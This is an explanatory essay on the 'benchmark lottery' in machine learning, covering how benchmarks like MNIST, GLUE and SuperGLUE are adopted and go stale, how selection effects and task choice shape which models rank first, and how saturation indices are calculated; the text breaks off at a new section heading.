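# The benchmark lottery: how machine-learning benchmarks go stale and how chance shapes which models appear to win

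## What a benchmark is, and what the "benchmark lottery" means

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are the field's main way to compare systems that learn from examples. Researchers use them to show that a new method improves on older ones, companies quote them when they release a model, and engineers consult them when choosing one. The *benchmark lottery* is the idea that the top-ranked method may owe its place partly to factors other than being better, such as which tests the field happened to adopt. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argued this in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021).

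*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when computer buyers compared rival machines on the same sample jobs. The practice reached artificial intelligence in the 1980s through DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded many promised advances and wanted to know whether the technology was improving. DARPA gave every team the same data and task, then graded the results on examples the teams had not seen.

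### One small example

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has nearly all the parts of a benchmark. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and is labeled with the digit it shows, from zero to nine. The usual version has 60,000 *training* images and 10,000 *test* images. A researcher may choose any kind of model and use the training images in any way, including distorting them to make more. The researcher keeps the test images out of training, then has the finished model label all 10,000 and counts the mistakes.

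The *metric* is the rule that turns those answers into one number, the *score*. For MNIST it is the error rate. In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the score of a model *f* is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where *N* is the number of test images, *x* an image, *y* its label, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. What the researcher would like to know is a different quantity, the error rate the model would have over all digits of this sort, including ones nobody has written yet. The score is an estimate of it. For the estimate to be a good one, the test images must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from the same source as the future digits, and there must be enough of them.

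Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept a list of results on his website. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, reproduces the list as it stood in February 1999. A simple linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearest-neighbour matching, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images, had 5.0%. A neural network called "boosted LeNet-4" had the lowest, 0.7%. A public list like this is a *leaderboard*, a method's place on it is its *rank*, and the best score so far is the *state of the art*. Two methods tied for second at 0.8%, a neural network and a quite different technique called a support vector machine. The leader was therefore ahead by a tenth of a percentage point, or about ten of the 10,000 test images.

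MNIST's test images are public, but an organiser can also keep a *private test set*. Netflix did this for the film-recommendation contest it ran from 2006 to 2009, using half of its hidden ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Because results on one narrow task reveal little about a general method, researchers often combine several benchmarks into a *suite* with one overall score. The most important example here is GLUE, a suite of eight datasets about understanding English sentences.

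Freiesleben and Zezulka report the phrase "iron rule" for the practice of justifying a new method largely by showing that it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. People who build products also rely on leaderboards, so that they don't have to compare every model themselves.

### The argument

Dehghani and colleagues spread their case over several sections. Put in steps, it runs roughly like this:

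1. Research follows the methods that win on the accepted benchmarks.
2. The accepted benchmarks are one choice among many that would have been about as reasonable.
3. Other choices would have put other methods first.
4. So a win reflects more than the merit of the method, and so does the direction research takes after it.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. When a family of models gets attention, more people adapt and tune it, which raises its scores. Dehghani and colleagues accept this as a valid way to make progress, but they ask how much the same time, talent and computing power would have improved another family. This makes merit hard to judge, because after five years of tuning, a family that won an early contest by luck may really be better than the rival everyone dropped, and nobody could tell from the current scores that luck had played a part.

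For step 2 they point to GLUE. Seven of its eight tasks ask how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. That format suits the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, because a Transformer can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. A suite of other plausible tasks, they suggest, might have encouraged other designs. (This is a conjecture, and they word it as one.)

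The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is an empirical claim. The paper's main evidence comes from rescoring existing models on parts of existing suites. Across the 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, six different models each rank first at least once.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt sets out good evidence on the other side in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Image classifiers rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far bigger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, and retrained the main model designs of the 2010s on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order, although accuracy figures do not carry over between datasets in this way. Step 3 therefore looks mostly false for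 that family of models and that task. Hardt does not expect rankings to be as stable on the multi-task suites that people now use to compare language models, where adding a few weak models to the table can reorder the leaders.

So the thesis needs checking field by field. It is also modest, because "more than merit" still includes merit, and Dehghani and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with much of the field's progress.

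### Where the extra comes from

The paper names four sources. Its experiments test only one, *task selection*, which covers which tasks go into the suite and how the suite combines their scores. Averaging, the usual method, favours models that do fairly well on every task. A model that is excellent at the one task a user needs but poor at another will rank in the middle.

Community pressure decides which suites count. Reviewers ask why a paper did not test on a particular dataset, so researchers learn to choose the safe ones. Dehghani and colleagues reviewed the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. A benchmark can become standard this way without having especially good questions.

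Benchmarks are also "stateful", in the paper's word, meaning that they change with use. The questions stay the same, but later methods compete against the know-how researchers have built up. For instance, researchers found that strong results on two of the GLUE tasks required training first on a third, larger dataset, and this became standard practice. A new method that cannot use this trick starts at a disadvantage, whatever its other strengths. Later researchers have also seen how earlier designs scored on the same test questions.

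The last source is the *freedom to pick one's own setup*, which the paper calls "rigging the lottery". Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, has no agreed way to split the popular datasets and no agreed metric. Papers therefore use different metrics, and in one case the same methods rank differently when the metric changes. Researchers can do this unintentionally, by keeping the experimental setup that favors their method.

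This last complaint is in tension with the others. When researchers don't agree on which tests to use, everybody can win on some test. A shared standard prevents that, but it makes the choice of tests matter much more.

### Three things called luck

A lottery is a random draw, but much of what is described above isn't random. Dehghani and colleagues apply the term to three problems that need different solutions: training runs that give different results (the "seed lottery"), someone making more attempts than others ("buying more lottery tickets"), and the selection of tasks.

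*Random variation* is the part of a result that would change if someone repeated the same training or the same kind of test. Training usually starts from random numbers (the "seed"), and the test questions are one sample of the questions someone could have asked.

A *selection effect* is the upward bias in a score that was chosen because it was the highest. Each model's score may be a fair estimate on its own, but the top score is highest partly because its errors happened to raise it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-repair tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard. Two models tied for first place at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. This bias can occur without cheating, and keeping the test questions private does not prevent it.

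*Contingency* means that the winner depends on one choice among several equally reasonable ones. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) examined a dispute over two standard procedures for training neural networks, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For one network on CIFAR-10, gradient descent won over a broad range of learning rates (the size of the steps in training), and Adam won at rates below about 0.001. Two careful teams that usually use different learning rates could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both results would replicate. The phrase "benchmark lottery" now often has this meaning. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) uses it for the finding that modest changes in a set of tasks produce different winners.

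Suppose a test has 500 questions. The leading model answers 400 correctly, and a team announces a new method that answers 405.

The method's better result could be random variation. In that case, the team trained the method once and happened to get a good run. Three more runs give 398, 402 and 399, and over many runs the two methods would score the same on average, so the claim "better on this test" has no support.

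The margin could be a selection effect. The team may have trained twenty versions, each with an expected score of 400, and published only the best. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 questions, the best of twenty will on average score four to five questions above the mean, which is the whole margin. A reader who sees only the published score cannot know about the other nineteen versions, and a new run of the winning version would probably score about 400.

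Or it could be contingency, meaning that the result depends on which test was chosen. Every run of the new method gets 405, every run of the old one gets 400, and the team reported everything it did. But most of the questions are algebra, and on an equally sensible test with more geometry, the old leader wins every time. The new method is better on this test, but the claim people will remember, that it is better at mathematics, doesn't hold.

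More training runs would expose the lucky run and do nothing at all about the algebra. Trying other tests, with one run on each, has the opposite weakness. (Real wins can mix all of these with the duller possibility that the new method is better.)

*Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven algorithms for spotting unusual records, such as fraudulent payments, on 690 datasets, varying one factor at a time. The choice of datasets and of hyperparameters (settings the researcher fixes before training) changed the rankings far more than random seeds did. Each of five algorithms came first in more than a tenth of the settings tried. Of the other two, one came first in only one of 1,016 settings and the other never did, so the choice of test can change which decent method wins but rarely makes a weak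 one win. These are light, classical algorithms, and seeds may matter more elsewhere. Dehghani and colleagues cite work in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, in which seeds alone produced large differences.

The same experiment also makes the distinction a little less clear. Klüttermann and colleagues drew their datasets at random from a pool, and the rankings became more stable as they drew more, as an average would. Anyone who regards a suite as a random sample of possible tasks can treat task choice as another source of noise. But GLUE's tasks were not a random sample, and there is no agreed pool of tasks to sample from.

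### Two other lotteries

The benchmark lottery is unrelated to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large neural network, before training, contains a much smaller network, called the "winning ticket". The smaller network could match the accuracy of the full trained network if researchers trained it alone from the same random starting values, for no more steps. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work that followed, all of which concerns parts of a single network rather than how methods rank against each other.

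The benchmark lottery is related to the *hardware lottery*, a term Hooker (2020) coined in *The Hardware Lottery* for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the chips and programming tools of its time, rather than because it beats rival ideas on merit. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the ingredients by the end of the 1980s, but large networks need enormous numbers of multiplications at once, and the ordinary processors of the time passed data through a narrow channel between memory and calculation. Graphics chips, built for video games, could do these multiplications, and researchers began using them for training in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores for a well-known image experiment; a year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Software also held neural networks back, because LISP and Prolog, the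 languages AI students had to learn until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules and made neural networks tedious to write.

The advantage still exists, but it now favors neural networks. Graphics chips and Nvidia's CUDA software remain the default even where rival hardware matches their specifications, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out, in discussing the Transformer and its competitors, that neglected ideas are not necessarily good ones.

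Hooker's hardware lottery determines which ideas researchers can feasibly train at a size where they would do well. The benchmark lottery then affects which of those ideas appears to win. Both outcomes depend mainly on which chips or tests happened to be in use, so a rerun with the same ones would favour the same winner. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and nobody can rerun the 1990s with modern chips. The effect of benchmark choice is much easier to check, because anyone who has the models' scores on each task can work out which model would have won with a different set of tasks.

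## How benchmarks are adopted, used and replaced

Dehghani and colleagues use examples from language and vision research to sketch five stages in a benchmark's life: inception, gaining traction or fizzling out, active use, maturity or decline, and renewal. A few famous benchmarks went through all five in two or three years, while many others never got past the second.

### The five stages

Some benchmarks begin as by-products of other research. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences that a system has to label positive or negative, appeared in a 2013 paper proposing a new method. Others are shared tests from the start, such as SQuAD (2016), a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and GLUE (2018), both of which had public leaderboards. GLUE also included the film-review sentences as one of its tasks.

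Whether a new test becomes widely used depends a good deal on its first months. Dehghani and colleagues compare the process to a post going viral, because early citations bring later ones. Tests in a crowded area, or with an awkward scoring procedure, tend to fade from use. A test can also become popular late. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues published a task on whether a network can match a verb to its subject. It became more popular from 2018, when researchers used it to show that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, handled sentence structure better than Transformers did.

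In the active stage, any new record gets attention. The example Dehghani and colleagues gave in 2021 was Long Range Arena, a 2020 suite for versions of the Transformer that can handle very long inputs. (One of them, Yi Tay, had led the work on it.)

Systems passed the estimated human score on GLUE unusually fast, within a little over a year of its release. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports overall scores of 63.7 for the strongest system without modern pretraining, 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT, 80.2 for Google's BERT, and 88.4 for the best system in early July 2019, compared with an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. On GLUE's diagnostic set, which uses sentence pairs to test particular points of grammar and logic, systems reached 0.42 and people 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The overall score had little room left to rise, even though the systems had not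 mastered the language understanding it was supposed to measure.

Researchers can continue to work on a mature benchmark for a long time. After systems matched human scores on SQuAD, people kept submitting entries that improved the record by hundredths of a percentage point.

Researchers usually renew a benchmark by making a harder version. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) added questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. QMNIST (2019) is a larger and more accurate replacement for MNIST's digits. SNLI (2015), which tests whether one sentence follows from another, led to MultiNLI (2017), which draws on more kinds of text.

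SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, shows how much a new benchmark can depend on the model that did best on the old one. Wang and colleagues asked the field for task proposals and received about 30. They ran a BERT-based system on the ones that met their criteria, asked people to do the same tasks, and removed any that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without training. They kept only the two hardest GLUE tasks. The final suite left plenty of room for improvement over BERT. This is a sensible way to get a useful test quickly, but it selects tasks that one model did poorly on, and using a different model could have led to a different eight tasks.

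A benchmark can also decline without an official successor. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were standard until recently. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models now score above 90 on MMLU and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither test, favouring harder ones such as GPQA Diamond and HLE. A company may also omit a test because of cost or publicity. But the Indian models in that comparison have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, so a developer that is catching up may be doing well on tests that now matter little.

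The stages do not always come in this order. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,079 histories of record scores, from 654 benchmarks, by shape. The record rose fairly steadily in 460, rose early and then flattened in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before jumping in the other 241, more than a fifth of the total. A flat record is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is finished.

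### Why so few become standard

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded benchmark results. They included 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more points in time. Use was very uneven, and among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. Across datasets from all years, the most popular 10% in language and 5% in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest in their field.

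These figures probably overstate neglect somewhat. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers against the website and estimated that it held only about a third of published record scores. Some benchmarks that look abandoned may still be used by researchers who did not post their results.

The same website was the source for Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, who asked how far each research community concentrates on a few datasets. A community here means the papers on one task, such as face recognition. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community uses *n* datasets, *x*ᵢ is the number of times it uses dataset *i*, and x̄ is the average, then

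$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

and a small correction multiplies this by *n*/(*n* − 1). The result is 0 if the community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one of them. Suppose a community has four datasets, and seven papers use the first while one paper uses each of the others. The corrected coefficient is then 0.60. That was also the median across communities in 2020.

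This analysis by Koch and colleagues covered 2,063 datasets, 26,691 papers and 133 tasks. The concentration of dataset use rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after they adjusted for the size and age of each community. A shortage of new datasets doesn't explain the rise. In the median community, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that community's own task, but 57.8% of dataset use went to datasets borrowed from other tasks. In computer vision, borrowed datasets made up 71.9% of use. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested on a dataset designed for image generation.

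Language research communities borrowed far less (27.4%), and concentration grew more slowly there, though the result for concentration changed somewhat with the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label. GLUE, the best-known example of the benchmark lottery, comes from this part of the field, where concentration was growing least.

"Reduced, Reused and Recycled" traced 43,140 uses of datasets to the institution of each dataset paper's last author. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half. The count leaves out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because their institutional records were missing; including them would reduce the number of institutions to seven. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded only by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government.

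Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few people used, all with first results in 2018. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, while none of the others did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a top university or company, compared with 20% of the others. The popular datasets also covered more kinds of task. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no detectable difference.

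In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 benchmarks for the safety of language models. Benchmarks with prominent authors got more citations, as did those whose code ran as supplied, though only 39% had such code. Benchmarks with cleaner, more maintainable code did not get more citations.

The evidence supports the claim that a benchmark's popularity depends on things other than how well it measures its subject, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks from famous names are bad. These are correlations in small samples, and a well-known laboratory may produce more useful data because it has more money. Koch and colleagues also give good reasons for concentration. Some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are available to only a few institutions, and a field has to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good. Working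 code is also a good reason to choose a benchmark.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found that more than 150 organisations had released models by early 2025, but that influence over benchmarks was much more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89 and three countries producing 83% of the benchmarks. They used a language model to infer where each benchmark's authors worked, so the exact figures may be off. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers rose from 10.07% of its sample in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025.

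Companies' release reports now help decide which of these tests count. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a benchmark as important if at least two such reports cite it. But the reports cover many benchmarks, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 in 61 reports.

### How GLUE became compulsory

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built the GLUE benchmark from existing datasets because, they said, language researchers had already implicitly accepted these as challenging and interesting. GPT and BERT then became well known partly through their GLUE scores, and researchers with rival models had to show how theirs compared.

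Dehghani and colleagues worry that this kind of expectation makes a faulty test hard to remove. Their example is SNLI. Researchers found in 2018 that a program could often guess its labels from only one of the two sentences it was supposed to compare. But SNLI was the accepted test for this kind of inference, and people kept treating it as mandatory for almost any paper on the subject. Some conferences have tried to reduce the pressure by telling reviewers that failing to beat the state of the art is not a valid reason to reject a paper.

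Their other complaint is that seven of GLUE's eight tasks match texts against each other, but the correct figure is seven of nine. The GLUE paper lists nine tasks, and two of them, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive, each involve a single sentence. The difference hardly affects the argument.

More importantly, GLUE's format was a deliberate choice. An earlier suite, SentEval, required a system to turn each sentence into a list of numbers without seeing the other one. Wang and colleagues dropped this rule because letting a model look across both sentences had been essential to the best results in translation, question answering and inference. GLUE therefore rewarded Transformers for an ability its creators wanted to encourage. Dehghani and colleagues accept that a method may deserve some credit for this ability, but reply that it often takes too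 much computation to be practical. A search engine that compared texts in this way would have to run the network on every candidate document for every query, whereas a separate list of numbers for each document can be computed once and stored. So whether GLUE was biased depends on the intended use.

Results in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) allow a rough check of whether GLUE's text-matching tasks decided which model won. The paper compares BERT, a Transformer, with a version of ELMo, a recurrent network. BERT scored 60.5 on the grammar task and ELMo 16.2. On film reviews, BERT scored 94.9 and ELMo 87.1. Both tasks use a single sentence, so an ability to match two texts can't explain BERT's lead there. The check is limited because the models also differed in training method and training text, and because it doesn't cover the pretrained convolutional networks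 that Dehghani and colleagues think a different suite might have encouraged. Still, it seems unlikely that a GLUE with fewer matching tasks would have put ELMo first.

### The case for a shared test

One objection is that a benchmark is useful because everyone uses it, which makes results comparable and focuses effort on one problem at a time.

Papers on models for satellite and aerial images share so few benchmarks that nobody can say which model is ahead. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 different benchmarks in 152 papers. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of papers used none of the top ten. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

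A shared test can also help outsiders gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark everybody understood, changed minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) gives a more general explanation for fast progress, which is that when researchers share data, code and a common challenge, anyone can rerun the current best method, change one thing and find out at once whether it helped.

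*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmark culture later narrowed the field. Several older approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy, which deep learning can reliably improve with more data and computing power. If researchers need a record score to publish in a good venue, it is safer for them to refine a method that already works.

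These two accounts are compatible. ImageNet could have helped neural networks gain acceptance and then, once they had been refined for years, made it hard for other approaches to do the same. Both accounts are hard to test because they depend on what would have happened without the benchmark. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a faster supply of new benchmarks reduced concentration, though a sudden rush could temporarily make it harder to agree on how to evaluate models. The geospatial case seems to me the best evidence here, and it supports having some shared test. It doesn't show that the test should stay the same for years, or that reviewers should require it of every paper.

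### Entering late

The GLUE task RTE illustrates Dehghani and colleagues' idea that benchmarks are "stateful". The task is to decide whether one short text follows from another, and it has only about 2,500 training examples. When GLUE was launched, systems scored about 56%, close to guessing. BERT reached 70.1% in late 2018. By the middle of 2019 the best result was 86.3%, so a new method that matched BERT's score would have been 16 points behind the best, even though the task was much the same.

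Part of that rise came from better pretraining, and part from training on a larger dataset first. Phang and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, the GLUE version of MultiNLI, before its final training on RTE. MNLI is a very similar task with 393,000 training examples. The score on RTE rose from 70.1% to 80.1%, and BERT's overall GLUE score rose from 80.4 to 81.8. That 1.4-point gain was slightly larger than the margin by which the best system later beat the human estimate.

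Other tricks followed, and an appendix to *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced a new pretraining method, lists the ones that had become standard:

- For WNLI, a task about what a pronoun refers to, use hand-written rules to pick out the candidate nouns and train the model to score them.
- For every task, train 30 copies of the model from different random seeds and combine the best ten.

A team with a new idea and one trained model per task was therefore competing with ensembles of ten models. The ELECTRA paper's appendix acknowledges that the tricks make clear scientific comparison harder, because they need a lot of computing power and different papers implement them differently. It therefore also gives ELECTRA's scores without them, chosen the same way the BERT team chose theirs.

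Researchers also reuse settings and whole models. ELECTRA used mostly the same training settings as BERT. In computer vision, most papers that build on the Vision Transformer start from the released pretrained network, since few groups could afford to train one themselves. Researchers with a new design that can't use those weights have to pay for its training and find settings for it before it can compete with a method that many groups have tuned.

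It is harder to show that any of this changed which model won. Phang and colleagues applied their extra step to three models, and it helped all of them. GPT's overall score rose from 74.1 to 76.9 and ELMo's from 62.2 to 65.9, both larger gains than BERT's, but the ranking stayed the same. On RTE, ELMo gained only about two points where BERT gained ten, so a trick can help one design much more than another. The extra step is also a real discovery about learning from few examples, and it would be odd to hold it against the models that benefited.

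Benchmarks sometimes change after release. GLUE's maintainers found that a flaw in one task, QNLI, let systems solve an easier problem than the intended one, and they released a corrected version. The overall scores in Phang and colleagues' paper use the old version, so they differ from those on the public leaderboard.

Dehghani and colleagues want more deliberate change of this kind. They recommend "living" benchmarks, to which the organisers keep adding new examples and tasks while retiring old ones. Annual contests in machine translation (WMT) and text search (TREC) already use new data regularly. This makes narrow tricks less valuable and reduces the disadvantage of entering late. However, scores from different years can't be compared directly unless somebody reruns the old systems on the new questions. Ott and colleagues also like the idea but doubt that it is practical enough for wide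 use.

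## Saturation: when a test stops telling the top models apart

Before an organiser retires a benchmark or replaces its questions, somebody has to decide that the old version has stopped working. People usually call such a test "saturated", but they use the word for several different situations, and a test can be in one without being in the others.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and those scores are also near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but still well below that limit, the benchmark has *stagnated*.

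Suppose the five best models all score about 35% on a set of olympiad problems. Nobody can rank them on that test, but next year's model might score 60%, which would make the test useful again. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) says this happened with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Scores clustered well below the maximum until developers changed how they built the models, and then scores rose again.

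### Better than people, and solved

Many writers call a test saturated once models beat people at it, as the newsletter article *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* does. Akhtar and colleagues don't use this definition, because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently, and because models can still differ from one another after they have all passed the human score.

GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 hardest questions from a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, people with relevant PhDs get 65% of these questions right. Skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with access to the web. In data that Akhtar and colleagues gathered when GPT-5 was among the newest models, the five best models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%.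 About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3%, so the test could still measure a good deal of improvement after models had passed the experts.

When models cluster near the top of a good test, it may simply mean that they can do the task, which is why Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral. But scores also cluster near the top when the test is too coarse to show the remaining differences, or when developers have spent years tuning models for that kind of question.

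Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a score supports a claim about ability only for the kind of system on which the test was validated. A score of 95% from a model whose developers never looked at the benchmark could mean something quite different from the same score after years of practice on similar questions. Schmon therefore treats saturation as evidence about the test, and applies this view to MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). If Schmon is right, writing a harder test, the usual response to saturation, leaves open what the old scores meant.

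Nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's ceiling is, either. Flawed questions can keep it well below 100%. OpenAI suspected this in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, when record scores on that test began rising more slowly.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first half of their definition into a number. They take the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard and compare the gap between first and fifth place with the size of gap that chance could produce. (With fewer than five models the result is unstable, and with many more it would mix current models with old ones.) Write *s*₁ for the top score and *s*₅ for the fifth, both as fractions between 0 and 1, and *n* for the number of questions. The typical chance error in the difference between the two scores is its *standard error*:

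$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

The index *S* then follows from the ratio *R* of the gap to this standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If first and fifth place are tied, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows, *S* falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", and anything smaller "very low".

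The exponent of 0.5 is unusual. The ordinary formula divides by the number of questions, but this one divides by its square root, so 500 questions count as about 22. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 87%. Then *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) is 0.09 and *s*₅(1 − *s*₅) is 0.1131, which add up to 0.2031. Dividing by 22.4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. The gap between the two scores is 3 points, so *R* is 0.31 and *S* is about 0.91, in the "very high" range.

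If all 500 questions count in full, with the same models and test, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, *R* rises to 1.49, and *S* drops to about 0.11, which is "low".

A bigger test helps less than one might expect. With the same two scores on 5,000 questions, the default version of the index is still "high", at about 0.73, even though a 3-point gap on a test that size is more than four times the ordinary standard error and so very unlikely to be due to chance.

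The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead. The top model therefore always counts as being at the ceiling, and the index measures only how closely the leaders cluster. LiveBench, a test whose organisers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 with a top score of about 79%. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, though its best model scores 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench has stagnated by their definitions, but its index is higher than MATH-500's.

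### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues began with benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports from major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only tests with clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. Of the resulting 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9.

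"Nearly half are saturated" means that on nearly half of these benchmarks the top five models were close together by the paper's measure. How close they have to be depends heavily on the exponent. Raising it from 0.5 to 1, so that every question counts in full, leaves only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) in the saturated category. Lowering it to 0, which ignores test size, leaves 23.3%. Using the top three models instead of the top five leaves 48.3%. Akhtar and colleagues report that most benchmarks move only to a neighbouring category, and that their order from most to least saturated hardly changes (rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92).

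They publish the details for five benchmarks, which is enough to recalculate the index with every question counted:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
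| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The order stays much the same, but three of the five end up in the lowest category. MATH-500, a very clear case of a saturated test, goes from "very high" to "low". Its top five models are separated by five questions out of 500, and the fifth-best still scores 98.2%.

That last result suggests that counting every question doesn't give a good saturation index either. On the full count, MATH-500 has a gap of 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to pass an ordinary significance test, yet the index classes the benchmark as unsaturated. The error may also be larger than the ordinary formula gives, because leaderboards often combine results that different teams obtained with different prompts and settings, and this noise doesn't shrink as a test gets longer. However, Akhtar and colleagues don't use that argument for their exponent,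 and they have no measurement that would favour 0.5 over, say, 0.7.

The published categories also fit poorly with the paper's own significance test. Akhtar and colleagues treat first and fifth place as statistically alike if the gap is no more than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to any index value above about 0.02. By that test, nearly every benchmark with "low" saturation would fail to separate its top five models. This includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, which the paper presents as still separating models well. That description is fair, since an 11-point gap on 2,500 questions is large. It looks doubtful because of the shortened question count.

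The study is a good guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the figure of 29 out of 60 depends on the choice of 0.5.

### Age, size and secrecy

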